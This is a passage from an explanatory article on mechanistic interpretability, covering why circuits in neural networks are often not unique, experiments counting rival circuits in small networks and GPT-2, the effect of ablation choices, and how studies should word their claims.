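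Choosing the smallest circuit also assumes that the network uses as few parts as possible. But in network B, the smallest circuits leave out two of the three units that the late part uses.

We could also require that the network fail when the circuit is removed. In network B, only the full set meets this requirement. But in other networks, more than one circuit can meet it, because some components may contribute against the correct answer. Suppose units a, b and c contribute s, s and −1.5s. Together they give 0.5s, which has the correct sign. Units a and b each give the correct sign alone, but removing either one leaves −0.5s, which has the wrong sign. So {a} and {b} both meet the requirement, though they share no units.

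Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, found related problems in the formal criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality that Wang and colleagues used for the IOI circuit. Some circuits satisfy all three criteria even though smaller circuits also satisfy them.

We could look for what the minimal circuits share instead of choosing among them. Adolfi and colleagues call the set of units that belong to every minimal sufficient circuit the necessary circuit. This set is always unique, but it may not explain much. With a pass mark of 7, it contains only the component worth 4, which is not enough to produce the answer, and in network B it is empty.

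### Restricting the map and refining the measurement

Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting the alignment map to directions when there is independent evidence that the variable is encoded linearly. This restriction excludes lookup tables, but it may still leave many candidates.

In network B, the base input could have s = +1 and the source input s = −1. If we swap the states along a direction q, the sum of the three units changes from 3 to

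3 − 6 cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between q and the diagonal (1, 1, 1). The output flips if this sum is negative, which is the case for every angle below 45°. So infinitely many directions have an IIA of 100%.

A finer measurement removes this ambiguity. A swap of the whole state would change the sum to −3. If we require a swap along q to do the same, the angle must be zero, so only the diagonal remains. (Opposite directions count as one because they produce the same swap.) This establishes uniqueness for the declared class, test and rule.

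Whether a finer test leaves only one passing direction depends on the network. In network A, we can measure the value of h1 instead of just its sign. Swapping along the h1 axis changes h1 from +1 to −1, and so does swapping along the diagonal, so at least two directions still pass.

### Requiring predictions for every state

A stricter test requires the hypothesis to predict the output for every possible hidden state, including states that no input produces. Suppose the late part takes three units that are each +1 or −1 and returns +1 or −1. There are eight possible states and 2⁸ = 256 possible late parts. Normal runs of network A or B produce only two of the states, so 64 late parts fit everything we can observe from those runs. Testing all eight states leaves only one.

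Sutter and colleagues describe a standard of this kind, under which the network and the algorithm must agree under all interventions on the algorithm. Their theorem uses the weaker standard usual in practice, where the inserted values must come from runs on real inputs, so it does not show that the stricter standard is trivial. But nobody can test every state of a model with thousands of real-valued coordinates per token, so a claim about all states would need a proof or assumptions about how the late part behaves between the tested points.

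Knowing the late part's output in every state is not enough to identify its algorithm. For example, "add the three units and take the sign" and "find two units that agree and return their value" give the same answer in all eight states. Whether these count as one explanation or two depends on the criterion for treating explanations as the same.

### Blocks of coordinates

Some theorems from statistics guarantee that a learned representation is unique up to specified changes. They apply to methods that divide a representation into blocks, which are groups of coordinates that together encode something. Under certain assumptions, these methods recover each block as a whole but not the individual coordinates inside it. Two training runs may therefore produce the same blocks but use different coordinates within them.

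In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study causal interpretations that assign one concept to each block of a representation. They prove that a change of representation preserves every such interpretation exactly when it transforms each block separately and reversibly and then optionally reorders the coordinates, provided we keep track of which coordinates belong to which concept.

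Mixing blocks causes trouble. For example, suppose x1 and x2 are two bits that each form a block, and we replace them with y1 = x1 XOR x2 and y2 = x2. This loses no information, because x1 = y1 XOR y2. But to set x1 to 0 in the new representation, we have to copy y2 into y1.

| State before the intervention (x1, x2) | The same state as (y1, y2) | After setting x1 to 0, as (y1, y2) |
|---|---|---|
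| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The value we need for y1 depends on y2, so we can no longer set the concept by giving one block a fixed value.

The theorem concerns all interpretations at once, so a change that mixes blocks must break at least one interpretation but may preserve the one we care about. The theorem also assumes that the blocks, the concepts and an exact match between them are given. It singles out a class of interchangeable representations but does not identify the components that carry out the computation.

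To illustrate the result, Zaghw and colleagues trained 11 small networks to encode and reconstruct artificial data. One served as a reference, and only four of the other ten reconstructed the data well enough to use. When they edited a concept in the reference network and transferred the edit to these four, the outputs were close to the correct ones. This is encouraging for the question about other training runs, but the networks' architecture matched the process that generated the data, which we cannot expect of a language model.

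### Counting equivalent interpretations as one

Another approach is to loosen the rule for when two interpretations are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Two circuits in different places, or in different models, can then count as a single interpretation. Different algorithms can still count as different interpretations. For XOR, a network with a single hidden unit that counts the true inputs has no separate units for "at least one" and "both", so its algorithm would probably still be distinct from one that uses those two units.

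Nobody can list all the networks that implement an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples, using a score called congruity. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then compare hidden states. Congruity is 0 if a model's states are always closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model, and 1 if they are closer only half of the time, the rate expected by chance.

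They first tested this on models that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six interpretations, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 models for each. Congruity was high between models with the same interpretation, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Earlier studies had found different circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 and Pythia. On that task, average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

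The score can separate broad types of algorithm, at least where the answer is known. It is based on the assumption that networks with the same interpretation have hidden states that are similar up to a linear transformation, and Sun and Toneva prove results that connect shared interpretation to this similarity. When the score succeeds, it identifies a class of equivalent interpretations, which may contain many circuits.

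For models that nobody designed by hand, it also needs a circuit to start from, because we make the variants by altering everything outside the circuit. In network B, if we set the units outside the circuit to zero, the variant computes sign(h2) when we take {h2} as the circuit and sign(h1) when we take {h1}. Any doubt about which circuit is right therefore also applies to the variants, and so to the score.

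## How many circuits experiments find

Researchers can count every circuit that passes a test only in very small networks. In language models, they have to search for other circuits that pass and count the ones they find.

### Complete counts in small networks

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. They then ran every possible circuit as a separate network, which is equivalent to setting everything outside it to zero. Of these circuits, 85 made no errors.

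For each perfect circuit, the researchers looked for ways to interpret its units as logic gates. A unit often allows several. Suppose a unit receives two binary signals, and its activation is 0 when neither is on, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are. The unit computes OR if we count activations above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we put the boundary at 1.5. The gates in later layers have to be consistent with the interpretation we choose, but many combinations of gates meet this requirement. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total, not counting those that only swapped the labels 0 and 1.

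They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and using interchange interventions to find units that implement it. They tried only two algorithms and found perfect alignment maps for both, 159 in total after excluding maps contained in others. The full count is probably much higher, because at least 56 different formulas for XOR would fit into a network of this depth.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal alignment maps rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal map, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

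Such counts can exaggerate how different the explanations are. The four circuits that pass in network A all contain h1 and differ only in which idle units they include. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* describes a similar pattern in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway, with increasingly many redundant circuits. Wider hidden layers also increased the number of equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly linked to uniqueness.

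A network that learns more tasks has fewer spare units, so it might allow fewer explanations. To test this, Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, but changed little after that. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which learn a great many tasks, allow fewer explanations than an XOR network. But they also have far more components, and in these experiments larger networks allowed more explanations.

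Méloux and colleagues also found rival circuits in a somewhat larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its early layers have 128 units each, too many for a complete search, but its last few layers have only three each. Those last layers contain 3,209 perfect circuits. Adding all the early layers to any of these gives a perfect circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

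### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues searched for rivals deliberately. Their method gives every connection in GPT-2 small a score for how strongly the circuit should keep it. Training then adjusts the scores to meet three demands:

- The circuit does the task with everything else set to zero.
- The circuit has few connections.
- The rest of the model fails at the task without the circuit.

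After finding one circuit, they run the search again with an overlap penalty. Training now minimizes

task error + a × (connections kept) + b × (performance of the rest) + c × (connections reused),

where a, b and c set the weight of each penalty. The last term makes it costly to reuse connections from the earlier circuit.

For the IOI task, this produced two circuits. Accuracy here is the share of prompts on which the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would give 50%.

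| | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 connections that belong to at least one of them, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from GPT-2 small's roughly 32,500 connections, would share about 46, or roughly half as many. On eight other benchmark tasks, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%.

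Even without the penalty, two IOI searches from different random starting points gave different circuits, with an overlap of 18.5%. Chen and colleagues warn that someone who ran only a few such searches might mistake this overlap for stability, since it is far above chance.

The circuits differ more in their connections than in their components. Each uses about 70% of the components, and these overlap by 64.2%. This isn't much evidence of a common mechanism either, since two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%. But a study can report similar or very different circuits depending on whether it counts components or connections.

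Chen and colleagues also ran 20 searches with the penalty. The resulting circuits had an average accuracy of 99.6% and together included 7,382 connections, of which all 20 shared only 11. Such a small overlap can occur even when searches often choose the same connections. If each search independently had an 80% chance of including a certain connection, the chance that all 20 included it would be about 1%. But 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no connection in common, so the 11 shared ones are worth examining.

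### The three connections that all 20 circuits share

Those 11 connections alone achieve over 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that three of them achieve 86.7%. These three form a chain from the input to the first MLP layer, then to one attention head in the eleventh layer, and then to the output.

All 20 circuits therefore contain the same short chain, which accounts for most of their accuracy. An average circuit has about 930 connections, so the low overlap between circuits mostly reflects connections that add little or that others can replace. Chen and colleagues say the extra connections may partly be noise.

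They nevertheless argue that even this core is not essential, and tested it by removing its connections from the otherwise intact model.

| Connections removed from GPT-2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Input to first MLP layer | 99.9% |
| First MLP layer to head | 99.9% |
| Head to output | 99.8% |
| Any two of these | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Removing any one connection breaks the chain but hardly affects accuracy, so GPT-2 can do the task without the chain. After a second cut, the model does worse than guessing, usually giving the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. The reason for this damage is less clear, since the chain was already broken, but the connections probably also belong to other pathways.

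The core matters more in the discovered circuits. When Chen and colleagues removed all three of its connections, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, and a new search that could not use these connections found no circuit above 80%. The IOI prompts mix two patterns, with the repeated name either second in the opening clause ("Mary and John ... John") or first ("John and Mary ... John"). But when the researchers searched for a circuit for each pattern separately, they found good circuits without the core.

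Every good circuit this method finds on the mixed task under zero ablation includes the same small core, so these results don't show that GPT-2 has no common mechanism for IOI. But the core is replaceable on either half of the task alone. How essential a component looks therefore depends on how broadly the researcher defines the task.

### Matching the whole output distribution

The number of competing circuits a search finds also depends on what a circuit must reproduce. Chen and colleagues tested this with edge pruning, another method that trains a score for each connection. It replaces the values of removed connections with values from another input instead of zero. They ran it from several random starting points with two goals, and report the lowest overlap between any two of the resulting circuits.

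| What the circuit must do | Lowest overlap | Average accuracy | Average number of connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the right name | 0.064 | 98.7% | 320 |
| Match all of the model's output probabilities | 0.340 | 97.0% | 499 |

On a task of completing documentation for Python functions, the stricter goal also raised the lowest overlap, from 0.109 to 0.344. Larger circuits overlap more by chance, but chance accounts for only about one percentage point at these sizes on IOI.

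Chen and colleagues think the extra agreement comes from connections that serve the model's general output rather than the task, so they regard the stability as only apparent. This may be true of some connections. But we would also expect greater overlap if a finer test ruled out more candidates, as it did for directions in network B. If so, some of the multiplicity comes from using too coarse a test. Even with the stricter goal, the two least similar circuits differ in most of their connections.

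### Groups of neurons that change an answer

Yavuz asked how many different groups of neurons can change a behavior, whereas the circuits so far had to produce one. The models answered questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model first has to identify the main character, Simba, and then the killer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their values at the last token with their values on a question about the first step alone, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The models then often gave the answer to the first step, in this case "Simba".

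Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one. A subset flips the answer if it makes the model score the intermediate answer (Simba) above the right one (Scar). The last column of the table shows how many questions have two subsets that share no neurons and each flip the answer.

| Model | Questions tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Flipped by two separate subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
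| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. Among the 12 selected neurons, the smallest subset that flipped an answer ranged from one neuron to eight, so flipping an answer never required all 12.

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident, as measured by the margin between the right answer and the intermediate one. Two separate subsets flipped the answer in 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4, and in 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory because the cutoff was chosen after seeing the results for Qwen and because the comparison mixes different questions and models.

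However, there is a simple arithmetic reason to expect this pattern. If the neurons' effects added up exactly, two separate subsets could each overcome the margin only if the whole group's effect was more than twice the margin. The median effect of the whole group was between 1.5 and 1.9 times the margin, depending on the model. The whole group's effect was somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects, which makes two such subsets a little more feasible. But the larger the margin, the harder it is for two separate subsets of the 12 neurons to each overcome it.

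In the other nine questions with a large margin, any two flipping subsets shared at least one neuron. Yavuz tested every subset of these 12 neurons, so they contain no separate rival by this measure. Several overlapping subsets may still work, so this doesn't establish uniqueness. Yavuz had Qwen answer the Lion King question with four different subsets of four neurons, all containing the same two neurons, and each produced "Simba". There may also be rivals among the neurons that Yavuz did not select.

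Values taken from an unrelated two-step question reduced the margin by about 85% to 92%. Much of the effect may therefore come from disrupting the right answer, so the results also don't establish that each subset encodes "Simba". They show that there are several ways to disrupt a model's answer, but the model need not have several circuits for computing it.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

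Researchers already knew that language models can tolerate damage. The backup name mover heads in the IOI circuit are one example. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a more general version, which they called the Hydra effect. When they ablated an important attention head or layer, another component compensated.

A small network, C, shows why this makes circuits harder to count. It has a main unit m, which always equals s, and a backup unit b, which equals s if m is zero and is zero otherwise. The output is sign(m + b).

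| Change | m | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | s | 0 | Correct |
| Set m to zero | 0 | s | Correct |
| Give m its value from an input with the opposite s | −s | 0 | Wrong |

Both {m} and {b} pass as circuits when we set the other unit to zero, so we would count two circuits. But b contributes nothing when the network runs normally. {b} passes only because setting m to zero for the test also activates b.

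Chen and colleagues argue that their rival circuits are active in normal runs and are not backups, and one result supports this. Removing the first IOI circuit from GPT-2 leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections, along with everything in neither circuit. If the second circuit were a backup, it should then take over, but accuracy falls to 46.2%.

The same result also raises doubts about their own description. The second circuit works when everything else is set to zero, but the model fails when the first circuit is removed, even though most of the second remains. So the circuits do not support the task independently inside the intact model. One likely reason is that both need the shared core, since removing just those three connections reduced the full model to 31.2%. Another is that other components push the output toward the wrong name when nothing balances them. Neither explanation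 implies that the second circuit is a backup, but both conflict with the idea of two complete mechanisms running side by side.

### Whether different circuits compute different things

Two circuits with different connections could still carry out the same computation. Two studies from 2026 tested this and came to opposite conclusions.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a task in which the model has to copy a word. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, after which the model should produce the target. They varied only how common the words were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, three per model for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control condition.

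The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found only in the circuit for one word-frequency band also improved performance on the others. In all models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also indicated that internal states were interchangeable between bands. Makou and colleagues call the apparent differences "phantom specialization". Repeated searches with words from the same band also found different circuits that performed the same function.

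A failure to find differences is convincing only if the method could have found them. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should use a memorized answer. Ablations in six of these models had already shown that the two rules relied on different components, and the method detected the difference. The method could still have missed very small effects on the copying task, or differences at single token positions or in features within a component.

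In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether circuits are reliable enough to serve as evidence in the technical documentation the EU AI Act requires. Mahale kept the model (GPT-2 small) and the task (IOI) fixed and varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including the search method, the kind of ablation and the measure of performance. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median overlap between two circuits was 4%. Conclusions about where the behavior is located also differed, with about 48% of the circuits placing it mainly in early layers and about 44% in late ones.

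To find out whether these were the same mechanism in different guises, Mahale checked whether the circuits were right on the same prompts. Simple agreement can mislead here. If two circuits are each right on 80% of the prompts and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

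Kappa is 0 if the circuits agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always agree. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of the prompts, but kappa was 0.015. Mahale concluded that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Copying a word | IOI |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| What varied | Frequency of the words | Search method, ablation, performance measure and four other choices |
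| Check for a common mechanism | Using circuits on other inputs and swapping internal states | Whether circuits are right on the same prompts |
| Result | Interchangeable | Not interchangeable |

The results conflict less than the conclusions suggest. Makou and colleagues kept the search method and the ablation fixed, so their circuits are alternatives under the same test. Mahale changed the test, and that can change which circuits pass.

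Mahale's circuits also vary in how well they do the task. A third of them have only ten connections, and the smallest circuits are right on about 51% of the prompts, hardly better than guessing. Two circuits that guess will not agree beyond chance, so their lack of agreement is no evidence that GPT-2 has two mechanisms. The most accurate circuits are right about 95% of the time, yet their kappa is also close to zero, mostly because their few mistakes occur on different prompts. Two incomplete copies of the same mechanism could also make mistakes on different prompts if they lacked different connections. To find out whether accurate circuits use different mechanisms, we would have to swap internal states between them, as Makou and colleagues did.

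The earlier study also leaves the question open for IOI, because copying a repeated word is a simple task that may have only one solution in these models. But its result means that low overlap is not enough to show that two circuits work differently. Mahale's finding is the most relevant to practice, since two competent analysts could easily choose different settings and report that different layers carry out the task.

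### Unstable estimates

A search can return different circuits because several good ones exist, or because it cannot reliably find any of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) studied the instability of common search methods. These methods estimate how much each connection matters on each of many prompts, average the estimates and keep the highest-scoring connections.

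When measured exactly for the IOI task in GPT-2, the effect of a connection varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. Calculating effects exactly takes too long in most studies, so researchers usually approximate them from gradients, which describe how the output responds to very small changes. With one popular approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

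Selecting connections by score can magnify this uncertainty. Suppose two connections have average scores of 1.00 and 0.98, and the circuit has room for only one. A slightly different set of prompts can reverse their order, so one replaces the other in the circuit even though their scores hardly change.

The researchers measured this by repeating the search on 100 bootstrap datasets, each drawn at random from the original prompts so that some prompts occur several times and others not at all. Across three models and three tasks, the overlap between the circuits averaged 0.561, and the circuits disagreed with the full model on an average of 44% of the inputs.

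That error rate matters when counting rival explanations, because a circuit that often disagrees with the model is not one. In one set of IOI experiments with an instruction-tuned Llama model, changing the search settings gave circuits with an overlap as low as 0.071, but every circuit disagreed with the model on at least 69% of the inputs. The differences between these circuits are evidence about the search, but they provide little evidence about how many mechanisms Llama has.

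Some results do suggest that more than one circuit exists. In GPT-2, the overlaps between bootstrap circuits sometimes formed separate clusters instead of varying around one value. Méloux and colleagues interpret this as the search alternating between a few distinct circuits that score equally well. If the instability came only from small random differences in the scores, we would expect the overlaps to vary more smoothly.

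We can separate the two explanations by retesting all the circuits on new inputs with the same pass mark and counting only those that pass. The 2025 XOR circuits made no errors on a task with only four basic inputs, so poor estimates cannot explain how many were found. Most of the IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found are also close to 100% accurate. These circuits clearly exist, but random choices during the search may well have determined which of the less important connections each one includes.

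### How far zero ablation creates the rivals

In network B, more circuits passed when values were replaced with zero than when they were replaced with values from another input. Zero ablation could also inflate the number of circuits found in language models.

Unrealistic replacement values cannot explain all the cases where experiments find multiple circuits. Makou and colleagues replaced removed connections with values from altered prompts, and their searches still returned different circuits. Edge pruning also returned different circuits. Yavuz used values from real questions and found separate subsets of neurons that flip the answer. In the XOR network, the 159 alignment maps passed a test that swaps values between inputs.

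But the choice of ablation affects how much circuits differ. Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds using ACDC, the search method whose circuits depend on the order in which it considers a layer's attention heads. They varied only that order.

| Replacement value | Connections in all circuits | Connections in at least one | Average size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From another input | 174 | 608 | 353 | 90.8% |
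| Zero | 302 | 6,951 | 2,195 | 87.5% |

When the replacement values came from another input, the circuits shared 29% of all the connections that appeared in any of them. When the replacement values were zeros, the circuits shared only 4%, even though they were six times as large and should have overlapped more by chance. Mahale also found that the combination of ablation and replacement values accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size.

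The chain of three connections suggests how zero ablation can create a circuit that does not describe the intact model. An attention head's queries and keys determine which earlier tokens it reads from, and its values determine what it copies from them. The chain supplies only the values. Nothing that varies between tokens reaches the queries or keys, so the head should read equally from every token in the prompt.

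Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a "negative name mover", which lowers the score of the names it attends to. If it attends equally to all tokens, it will lower the repeated name more than the other, because that name occurs twice. The right name then scores higher. This would explain how three connections can get 86.7% of the prompts right, but it is an inference from how attention works, and Chen and colleagues do not report testing it. In the intact model, the head attends mainly to the right name and lowers its score.

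## How a study should word its claims

Two of the IOI circuits in GPT-2 each do the task perfectly when everything else is set to zero, although they share only about 4% of their connections. A study that finds either one is right to call it "a circuit that can do the task" but wrong to call it "the circuit that does the task".

### Seven claims and their evidence

The table lists seven claims, roughly from weakest to strongest. The example sentences come from an imaginary study of how a model carries in two-digit addition, and their numbers are invented.

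| Claim | Least evidence required | A sentence it supports | A sentence it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe that beats chance on new inputs | "A linear probe reads the carry from layer 15 with 97% accuracy." | "Layer 15 computes the carry." |
| Outputs agree | Agreement on new inputs, by a named measure and under a named ablation | "With all other heads at their averages, these 14 heads give the model's answer on 96% of sums." | "The model adds with these 14 heads." |
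| Causal effect | A change in the output that does not occur when we treat random components the same way | "Setting these 12 neurons to zero lowers accuracy from 99% to 70%." | "These neurons encode the carry." |
| Content-dependent effect | The output changes with values from inputs that differ in the variable, but not with values from inputs that share it | "The answer changes when we insert values from a sum with the other carry." | "Later layers add the carry to the tens digit." |
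| Use as the hypothesis predicts | The predicted output after swaps on new pairs, and evidence that the swap works through a route that is active in normal runs | "On these sums, later layers take the carry from this direction and add it to the tens digit." | "The model cannot carry without this direction." |
| Necessary under a named ablation | The behavior fails without the component but survives the loss of random components of the same size | "With this direction at its average value, the model gets sums with a carry wrong." | "Nothing else in the model encodes the carry." |
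| Unique in a declared class | A test of every candidate in the class, or a proof that covers them all | "Of the 4,095 non-empty sets of these 12 neurons, only this one passes our test." | "This is the model's circuit for addition." |

A claim further down the table does not imply all the claims above it. A neuron can be necessary under zero ablation because it supplies a constant, in which case its content doesn't matter. The late part of network B uses h2, but its output stays the same when h2 is removed. Uniqueness depends on the test, and even if only one circuit reproduces the model's outputs, the intact model may not work that way. A study should therefore name each claim it tested, not only the strongest.

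Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims on a coarser scale, the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first rung covers associations, the second covers the effects of interventions, and the third covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

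The main example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, we can say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, we can claim that the change had this effect under the tested conditions. We can't claim that we have found the refusal mechanism or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

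Most of the distinctions in the table fall within the second rung of Pearl's causal ladder, intervention. Running a circuit alone, setting neurons to zero and swapping a code are all interventions, but they support different claims. A study that describes its evidence only as "causal" doesn't specify which of these claims it can defend.

### Why output agreement and causal effect are different evidence

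We test output agreement by ablating everything outside the component, which shows what the component can do on its own. We test causal effect by ablating only the component, which shows what the rest of the network can do without it.

All four combinations of results are possible, even in tiny networks. Network A, which uses only h1, and network B, which adds all three units, are examples of three of them. A third network, which outputs sign(c × s) with c always 1, is an example of the fourth. Ablation here means setting a value to zero, and a network whose total is zero gives no answer.

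| Component | Output with only this component | Output without this component | Outputs agree? | Causal effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 in network A | Correct | No answer | Yes | Yes |
| h2 in network B | Correct | Correct | Yes | No |
| c in the third network | No answer | No answer | No | Yes |
| h2 in network A | No answer | Correct | No | No |

Neither a high agreement score from running the circuit by itself nor a large drop after ablating it in the intact model can replace the other test. A study that ran only one of these tests should not use a word like "responsible", which suggests that the circuit passed both.

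### One abstract, rewritten twice

Consider an invented abstract:

> We identify the circuit the model uses to add two-digit numbers. It consists of 14 attention heads and explains 96% of the model's behavior. The circuit computes whether the ones digits carry and adds the carry to the tens digit.

Suppose two studies had this abstract. One only compared the outputs of the 14 heads with the model's. The other used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the carry, and its swaps succeeded. The two right-hand columns of the table, read from top to bottom, give the rewritten abstract for each study.

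| Original | Study with output agreement only | Study with successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| We identify the circuit | We find a circuit of 14 attention heads | We find a direction in the residual stream after layer 15 |
| the model uses | that can produce the model's answers | that changes the model's answers as a carry would |
| to add two-digit numbers. | to sums in the format "27 + 64 =". | to sums in the format "27 + 64 =". |
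| It consists of 14 attention heads and explains 96% of the model's behavior. | With every other head at its average over 1,000 sums, the circuit gives the model's answer on 96% of 500 new sums. | When we insert the value from a sum with the other carry, the answer changes by 10 as predicted in 93% of 2,000 new pairs. With a value from a sum with the same carry, the answer stays the same in 98%. |
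| The circuit computes whether the ones digits carry and adds the carry to the tens digit. | We did not test whether these heads compute a carry. | We did not test whether the model relies on this direction in normal runs. |
| (Nothing about the candidates) | Our candidates were sets of attention heads, and we left the MLP layers intact. | Our alignment maps were rotations of the residual stream at the last token, and we swapped one coordinate. |
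| (Nothing about rivals) | Ten more searches, with a penalty for reusing heads, found three other circuits that score at least 95%. | Five more searches, restricted to directions at right angles to this one, found none above 60%. We did not test every direction. |
| (Nothing about stability) | Across 100 resampled sets of prompts, the average overlap between two circuits was 0.58. | Across 100 resampled training sets, the average cosine similarity between two directions was 0.91. |

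Changing "the circuit" to "a circuit" removes only the claim that there are no others. That claim is false for the first study, whose searches found three circuits. The second study found no other circuit in five searches, but they could have missed one, so it reports the searches and leaves open whether the circuit is unique.

Both versions drop "uses", but for different reasons. In the first study, the model that produced the 96% had most of its attention heads ablated, so the result shows what the remaining heads can do. The second study shows how later layers respond to a swap, but the swap might work through a pathway that is inactive in normal runs. If the researchers also identified the components that write to this direction and those that respond to it in normal runs, they could say that later layers use it as the carry.

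A study should name the ablation in the same sentence as the percentage, because a different ablation would give a different percentage. It should also name the class of alignment maps there, for the same reason. A result of 93% with rotations is informative if control maps can't produce absurd effects equally well. Even 100% would be little evidence about the model if the study allowed arbitrary invertible maps, because such maps can fit any algorithm.

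The new versions are much longer than the original. If space is short, the details about candidates and stability can move to the methods section, but the article, the verb and the ablation should stay in the abstract because many readers will read nothing else.

### Careful limits in recent papers

Yavuz gives an example of how to limit a claim about a group of neurons. The interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, and the model's answer to a riddle about The Lion King changed from "Scar" to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, while removing 18 random neurons left it at 0.91. Yavuz accepts this as a real causal experiment but calls such a result "an existence proof for a sufficient intervention". That wording leaves open whether all 18 neurons are necessary.

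Yavuz applies the same standard to the smaller models in the study. The smallest sets of neurons that flip an answer are smallest only among the 12 selected neurons, so the paper says they "are not the model's circuit". It also says that its results have no bearing on Goodfire's particular neurons. Yavuz recommends that such demonstrations report three things besides a comparison with random neurons:

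- what happens when the neurons take their values from comparable inputs,
- how many neurons a successful subset needs,
- how strongly the model preferred its original answer.

Studies should word negative results just as carefully. Han and colleagues found that a probe could barely detect a model's final answer just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate. To learn how weak a signal the probe could detect, they added an artificial one to the hidden states. At a thirtieth of full strength, this signal raised the probe's accuracy from 22% to about 25%, where chance was 19%. They concluded that any natural signal of this kind must be weaker still, but that the model might encode its answer in a form the probe can't read. It is therefore safer and more useful to write "We found no signal stronger than this one" than "the model has not decided".

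Han and colleagues treat their failed steering experiment in a similar way. Steering changed none of 400 answers, even at the point where the model writes its answer, so they call the experiment uninterpretable and do not count it as evidence that the probe's direction has no effect. They also sort their results into five tiers of evidence and state which tier supports each claim in the abstract. They describe their main analysis as "pre-specified" rather than "preregistered" because the record of their plans is not public.

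Output agreement can also be a comparison between two interventions, as in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A sparse autoencoder gives each feature a coefficient, and different methods can assign different coefficients to the same activation. The researchers used the coefficients of features related to grammatical number to push a model from "is" toward "are" or the reverse. They did this once with coefficients from the autoencoder's own encoder and once with recalculated ones.

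Whether the two versions agreed depended on how the researchers matched their strength. The encoder's version changed a Llama model's preferred verb on 175 of 304 inputs. When the recalculated version changed the activations by the same amount, it failed to change the verb on 11 of those 175 inputs and changed it on 1 other input. When the researchers instead matched how far each version moved the model's output probabilities, the two versions agreed on every input.

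Zhang and colleagues do not present this perfect agreement as a sign that either version is faithful, since the encoder's version was only a reference point. They also report losses and gains separately, because the net loss of 10 would not show that the two versions disagreed on 12 inputs. In another test, they could match the strengths on only 16 of 40 inputs, so they limit that result to those 16. They warn readers not to treat a small discrepancy as evidence that an explanation is correct or a model safe to deploy.

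### What recent standards ask for

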